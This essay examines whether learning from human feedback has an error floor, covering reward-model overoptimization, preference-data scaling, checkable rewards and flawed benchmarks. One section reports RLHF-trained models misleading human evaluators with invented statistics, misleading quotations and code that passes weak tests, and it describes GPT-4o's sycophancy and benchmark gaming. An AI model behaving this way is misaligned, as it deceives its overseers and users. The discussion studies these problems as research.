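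In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the model that defines the truth also supplies the labels, so the labeller has no blind spot. Answers can therefore get worse under optimisation even when every label is right, and a decline under real human feedback is not in itself evidence that the labels lack information. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between labels and what people really want would be a further source of error, which their experiment leaves out.

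Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of computation separately from that of data. Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new labels during training can also help, because they cover the kinds of answer the model has started to give. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final score.

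Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### What more comparisons buy

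Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, they prove that the average gain in reward satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes that each answer's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Comparisons then provide no information about answers that nobody compared, so a model can do no better than pick the best answer that somebody compared. The best of n draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log n), which is 3.0σ for 100 draws and 4.3σ for 10,000.

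In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M fitted better than log M when the labels had no noise.

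A curve like this never levels off, but it can easily look as if it does. After going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, achieving the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion. The optimal amount of optimisation also grows slowly. On this theory, 500 times as many comparisons justify raising the limit K by only about 6 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with random errors in a third of the labels. The curve kept roughly the same shape, as expected from errors that average out. The fit is weaker evidence about why the curve has this shape. The test prompts were new and nobody had compared any of their answers, so the proxies must have generalised in a way that would be impossible if rewards were independent. Because the labelling model's judgements again count as the truth, the experiment can't show what happens when a labeller makes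 systematic mistakes.

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues found diminishing returns in a fuller training pipeline, with models of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. Performance improved early in training, but further data added little, even though the reward kept rising. Larger language models gained less from a reward model of fixed size, as Gao and colleagues had also found. Reinforcement learning with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four sampled answers per prompt raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3.

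For maths and code, the reward model learned from labels that recorded whether an answer was correct, so human judgement does not explain this. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers (best-of-n) also improved results much more than training did. Best-of-n gets several attempts at each question, but the comparison still suggests that training did not use all of the reward model's information. Hou and colleagues suspect that both the reward model and the optimisation method are responsible.

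More data can even reduce performance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance dropped when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper suggests that this happened because good prompts were scarce, which is a separate problem from any limit on what labellers can convey.

### Learning correctness from votes

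The best available test of a floor uses human judgements as labels and correct answers as the target. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Users' votes determined which answer in each pair counted as better. Several of the evaluations had answers that don't depend on votes, such as whether code works or a maths solution is right.

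On those tests, the smallest model didn't improve however many votes it learned from. The middle one improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, their results would have looked like an error floor. All three models improved steadily with more data on another set of tests, which used answers that read well but contained planted errors or missed the point of the question.

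The advantage of size persisted after further training on the same preference data, about 800,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model then preferred the right answer, or the one that users preferred in the last row, after a correction for length and formatting:

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 57.6% | 63.8% |
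| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 76.8% | 82.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62.4% | 65.4% |
| Users' choices on Chatbot Arena | 66.8% | 68.9% |

Much of the improvement may come from what the larger model learned in pretraining, so the results don't contradict the theorem. But they are evidence against the broader claim that a larger model can't get more out of the same human labels. A lot of error remains, as the science questions show, but two model sizes aren't enough to tell whether it would level off as models grow.

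Wang and colleagues also came close to testing whether better labels improve the same model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. Average accuracy on five tests with known answers was 62.1% with Stack Exchange, 59.4% with Reddit and 57.7% with Quora. The sites differ in their questions as well as their voters, so the votes may not fully explain the differences in accuracy.

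In tests of people's tastes, however, more training data did not reduce the loss. Wang and colleagues compared their models with votes on Chatbot Arena, expert ratings and GPT-4's judgements, and found no improvement on any of the three. They suspect that the models and the judges favoured different styles. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when Stack Exchange users had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Only the second figure improved with training, as the model came to rely less on length. It would therefore score worse against judges who like long answers.

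That can't be the whole explanation, because the results on expert ratings were also flat, and correcting for style made little difference to them. In any case, a flat curve here is weak evidence for a floor, because the test answers are other people's preferences, which Stack Exchange voters may not share.

After a long period of slow decline, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million preference pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but the drop happened in only one reported run.

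### Models that mislead their evaluators

Optimising for human approval could also make people worse at judging, because it favours mistakes they don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. In one task, people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests for it.

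For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's assessments of similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot study.

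Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. People's judgement got worse in all three settings:

| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, assessments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
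| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, people did worse than if they had guessed. The trained model invented statistics or picked misleading quotations to support its answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test a student tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they hadn't become careless.

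Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead. Those models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. An error that goes away when only the supervision improves would support the floor hypothesis, but this change removed the reward model's mistakes as well as the labellers'. A cleaner test would have kept a learned reward model and trained it on correct labels.

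That gap matters because the reward models may have been faulty. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, by making the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran only one of the experimental settings, and found no evidence there for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. A reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen maintains the setup was realistic, but the reader finds this unconvincing. Until someone repeats the other settings with corrected code, the figures in the table are weak evidence about ordinary training.

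In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

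A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was honest or good for them, so the ratings lacked information that OpenAI needed. Yet the main reward signal evidently contained some of that information, and the expert testers noticed the problem before the release. OpenAI had better human judgements than the ratings but gave them too little weight. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

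## Signals that do not pass through the labeller

Running a program shows whether it crashes, whatever the labeller thinks of it. How much such evidence lowers the error floor depends on what it adds to her labels. Write S for her label and A for an auxiliary signal, which is evidence about the target that doesn't come through her. The chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(Y^*;S,A) = I(Y^*;S) + I(Y^*;A\mid S)$$

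The last term measures only the information A adds to the label, so an accurate signal can still contribute nothing. Suppose a test suite catches all the visible bugs in the patch example and none of the hidden ones. Its results carry 0.557 bits per patch, but they duplicate the labeller's noiseless verdicts, so the floor stays at 10%.

A better test suite catches 80 of the 100 hidden bugs and never fails a sound patch. If the developers reject every patch that the labeller or the tests reject, 20 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2%.

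| Signal added to the noiseless label | Bits beyond the label | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that catch only visible bugs | 0 | 10% |
| Crude test that fails 40 hidden bugs and 60 sound patches | 0.036 | 10% |
| Tests that catch 80 hidden bugs | 0.287 | 2% |
| Tests that catch all 100 hidden bugs | 0.414 | 0% |

Rodriguez Dominguez states the general result as a proposition. If the last term of the chain rule is positive, the lower bound on the error can't rise, and it falls if the rate–distortion function is strictly decreasing in the relevant range. His proof covers only this bound, which he derives from that function. The error itself may not fall, as the crude test shows. When a patch that the labeller passed fails this test, the chance that it has a bug rises from 14% to 40%. The patch is still more likely to be sound, so if all mistakes are equally bad, the developers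 do best to ignore the test. If shipping a bug is five times as bad as rejecting a sound patch, the same test reduces the loss from 500 to 360.

The proposition also covers a sufficient signal, one for which

$$I(Y^*;A\mid S) = H(Y^*\mid S)$$

The floor is then zero, almost by definition, because the condition already requires that the label and the signal together determine the answer. The answer keys in the GSM8K and HumanEval experiments meet this condition trivially. Such a signal is harder to find for a task where nobody has the answers.

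A model that learns from the combined verdicts may not have the same 2% error. If the 20 bugs that the tests miss resemble the 80 that they catch, the model will probably reject all 100. If the 20 are a different kind of bug, such as those that appear only on hardware the developers don't own, the model will learn to accept them.

The tests also show which rule the developers want, which the labeller's verdicts could not. One failed load test on a patch that she always passes rules out the rule "no bugs that she would find", provided that the learner knows the tests reflect the developers' standard. Whoever decided that a crash under load counts as a failure supplied that bit of information, and the computer then works out the result for each patch.

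### Learning from results

The classic comparison is from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned by playing against itself, with only the result of each game as its reward. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict the moves in games between strong human players. The human-trained network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professional moves, so choosing between the two by how well they matched human play would have favoured the weaker player.

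The two networks had the same design, so architecture doesn't explain the result. But they differed in their supply of games as well as in the kind of signal, since self-play kept producing new games while the collection of human games was fixed.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a similar approach for language models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and learned without human-written examples of reasoning. Simple programs checked its final answers and rewarded it for using the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, which a check on the final answer can't detect. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and, for general questions, reward models trained on preferences.

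Like a thumbs-up, a check on an answer carries at most 1 bit, and less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds 15.6% of the time, each check carries 0.62 bits, and if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each carries only 0.011 bits. But a computer can easily run such checks millions of times, and the labeller's blind spots don't affect the results.

Zhao and colleagues credit training on checkable results with the greatest advances in reasoning, tool use and acting as an agent. They assume that later training only selects among skills a model already has. This is further supported by the finding that models can learn to reason from another model's worked solutions, even flawed ones. If the assumption holds, the checker adds little mathematical knowledge and mainly identifies which of the model's habits lead to correct answers.

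### The mathematics results of 2026

In September 2026 an AI system produced a proof that no labeller could have graded against a known solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents it as an answer to whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and reached a solution after 88 hours. OpenAI released a written proof and a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Producing and checking the formal proof took another 17 hours.

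On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 372 solved problems, only 127 of them with formal proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs, perhaps because OpenAI had added more of these proofs by then.

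The rest depend on people or other models to find mistakes by reading, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

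Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October. OpenAI published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't check that claim.

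Even a formal proof may not validate the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement about the polynomial

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

The argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. The Lean check correctly confirmed the theorem but did not reveal the error in the original argument.

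They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five and reaches its result by a different route. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

A formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true without settling whether the written argument for it is sound. It also doesn't measure how much mathematicians can learn from that argument. The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it.

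### Why the successes don't refute the theorem

AlphaGo Zero learned from game results and R1-Zero from answer keys, so neither falls under Rodriguez Dominguez's theorem, which assumes that all information about the target comes through people. A counterexample would be a model that had only the human signal and still got below the floor the theorem predicts for it.

This defence can be overused, because if we explain every success afterwards by finding some auxiliary signal, no result could count against the claim. To test the claim, researchers have to list the learner's sources of information in advance. The mathematics results are less informative here than the Go experiment, because they don't include a matching model that learned only from human judgements.

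The successes make the claim less important in practice. Where developers can run code, check a formal proof or score a game, a labeller's blind spots need not limit what a larger model learns, and more computing power allows more checked attempts. The claim matters most for tasks without such a check. Zhao and colleagues give writing research reports and planning trips as examples, because success in them comes in degrees and takes human feedback to judge.

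### Who writes the checker

People usually write the tests, answer keys and formal statements that a checker uses, and they can leave things out just as a labeller can. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with tests, shows how hard this is to prevent. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole set is flawed.

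In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered one fault in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three.

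Such errors are systematic, because a test that rejects a correct fix will reject it on every attempt. They also reward models for knowing what the tests require rather than for being able to fix the fault. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it examined had seen some of the problems or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible, and in one of them it used a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, which it remembered from the software's release notes.

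OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers working with AI agents identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Some of the benchmark's tests fail correct solutions, while others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the researchers working with AI agents chose it in 4.1%.

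In eight months, the best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Broken tasks alone can't explain such a large rise, but the final score can't be a clean measure of programming ability.

If developers use flawed tests as a reward, training also changes the kind of code the tests check. The 2% error in the patch example assumes a fixed mix of patches. A model trained against the tests gets full reward for any bug that both the tests and the labeller miss, so such bugs could become more common.

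The weak point of a formal proof is the statement to be proved. Someone has to check that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem matches the Clay Mathematics Institute's version. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This is a worst-case result, and a single statement is much easier to check than a whole paper. Once mathematicians have compared the formal statement and its definitions with the original, they can rely on the computer to check the proof.

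### When the target is what people value

A program can check that a holiday plan fits the traveller's budget and that her trains connect, but not whether she would rather spend a free day in a museum or on a beach. No instrument measures that preference directly. If the labeller is a stranger, asking the traveller herself adds information.

Her later behaviour and judgements can add more information. She might go home early, book a similar trip, or decide a month later that a plan she rated highly was exhausting. If these reveal something her rating left out, the last term of the chain rule is positive, even though the evidence still comes from her.

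This evidence also has gaps. She takes only one of the trips on offer, so we learn little from her experience about the plans she turned down. She may book again because it is cheap, not because she enjoyed it. If she enjoyed the trip at the time but regretted it afterwards, someone has to decide which judgement counts. Her rating has no error floor by definition if the rating itself is the target, but it may be systematically wrong if the target is what she would think after reflection. Measurement cannot determine which target to use, or how to weigh her enjoyment against the interests of people who live in the crowded town she visits.

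David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions instead of from human prejudgement. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. The user's feedback would still adjust which measurements the agent pursues, so a small amount of human input could guide a large amount of learning.

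Consequences can reveal facts that a labeller misses. A monitor can measure what a diet does to a user's blood pressure over six months, which an expert can't observe when approving the diet. But the measurements don't determine what the user wants. A drug can lower her resting heart rate without making her fitter. If she notices, she can correct the reward with very little information, but if she doesn't, the agent keeps pursuing the wrong goal. Some consequences also arrive too late or do lasting harm. An agent shouldn't have to give someone a dangerous dose to learn that it is dangerous. In such cases, an expert's judgement beforehand is worth having even if it limits what the agent can discover.
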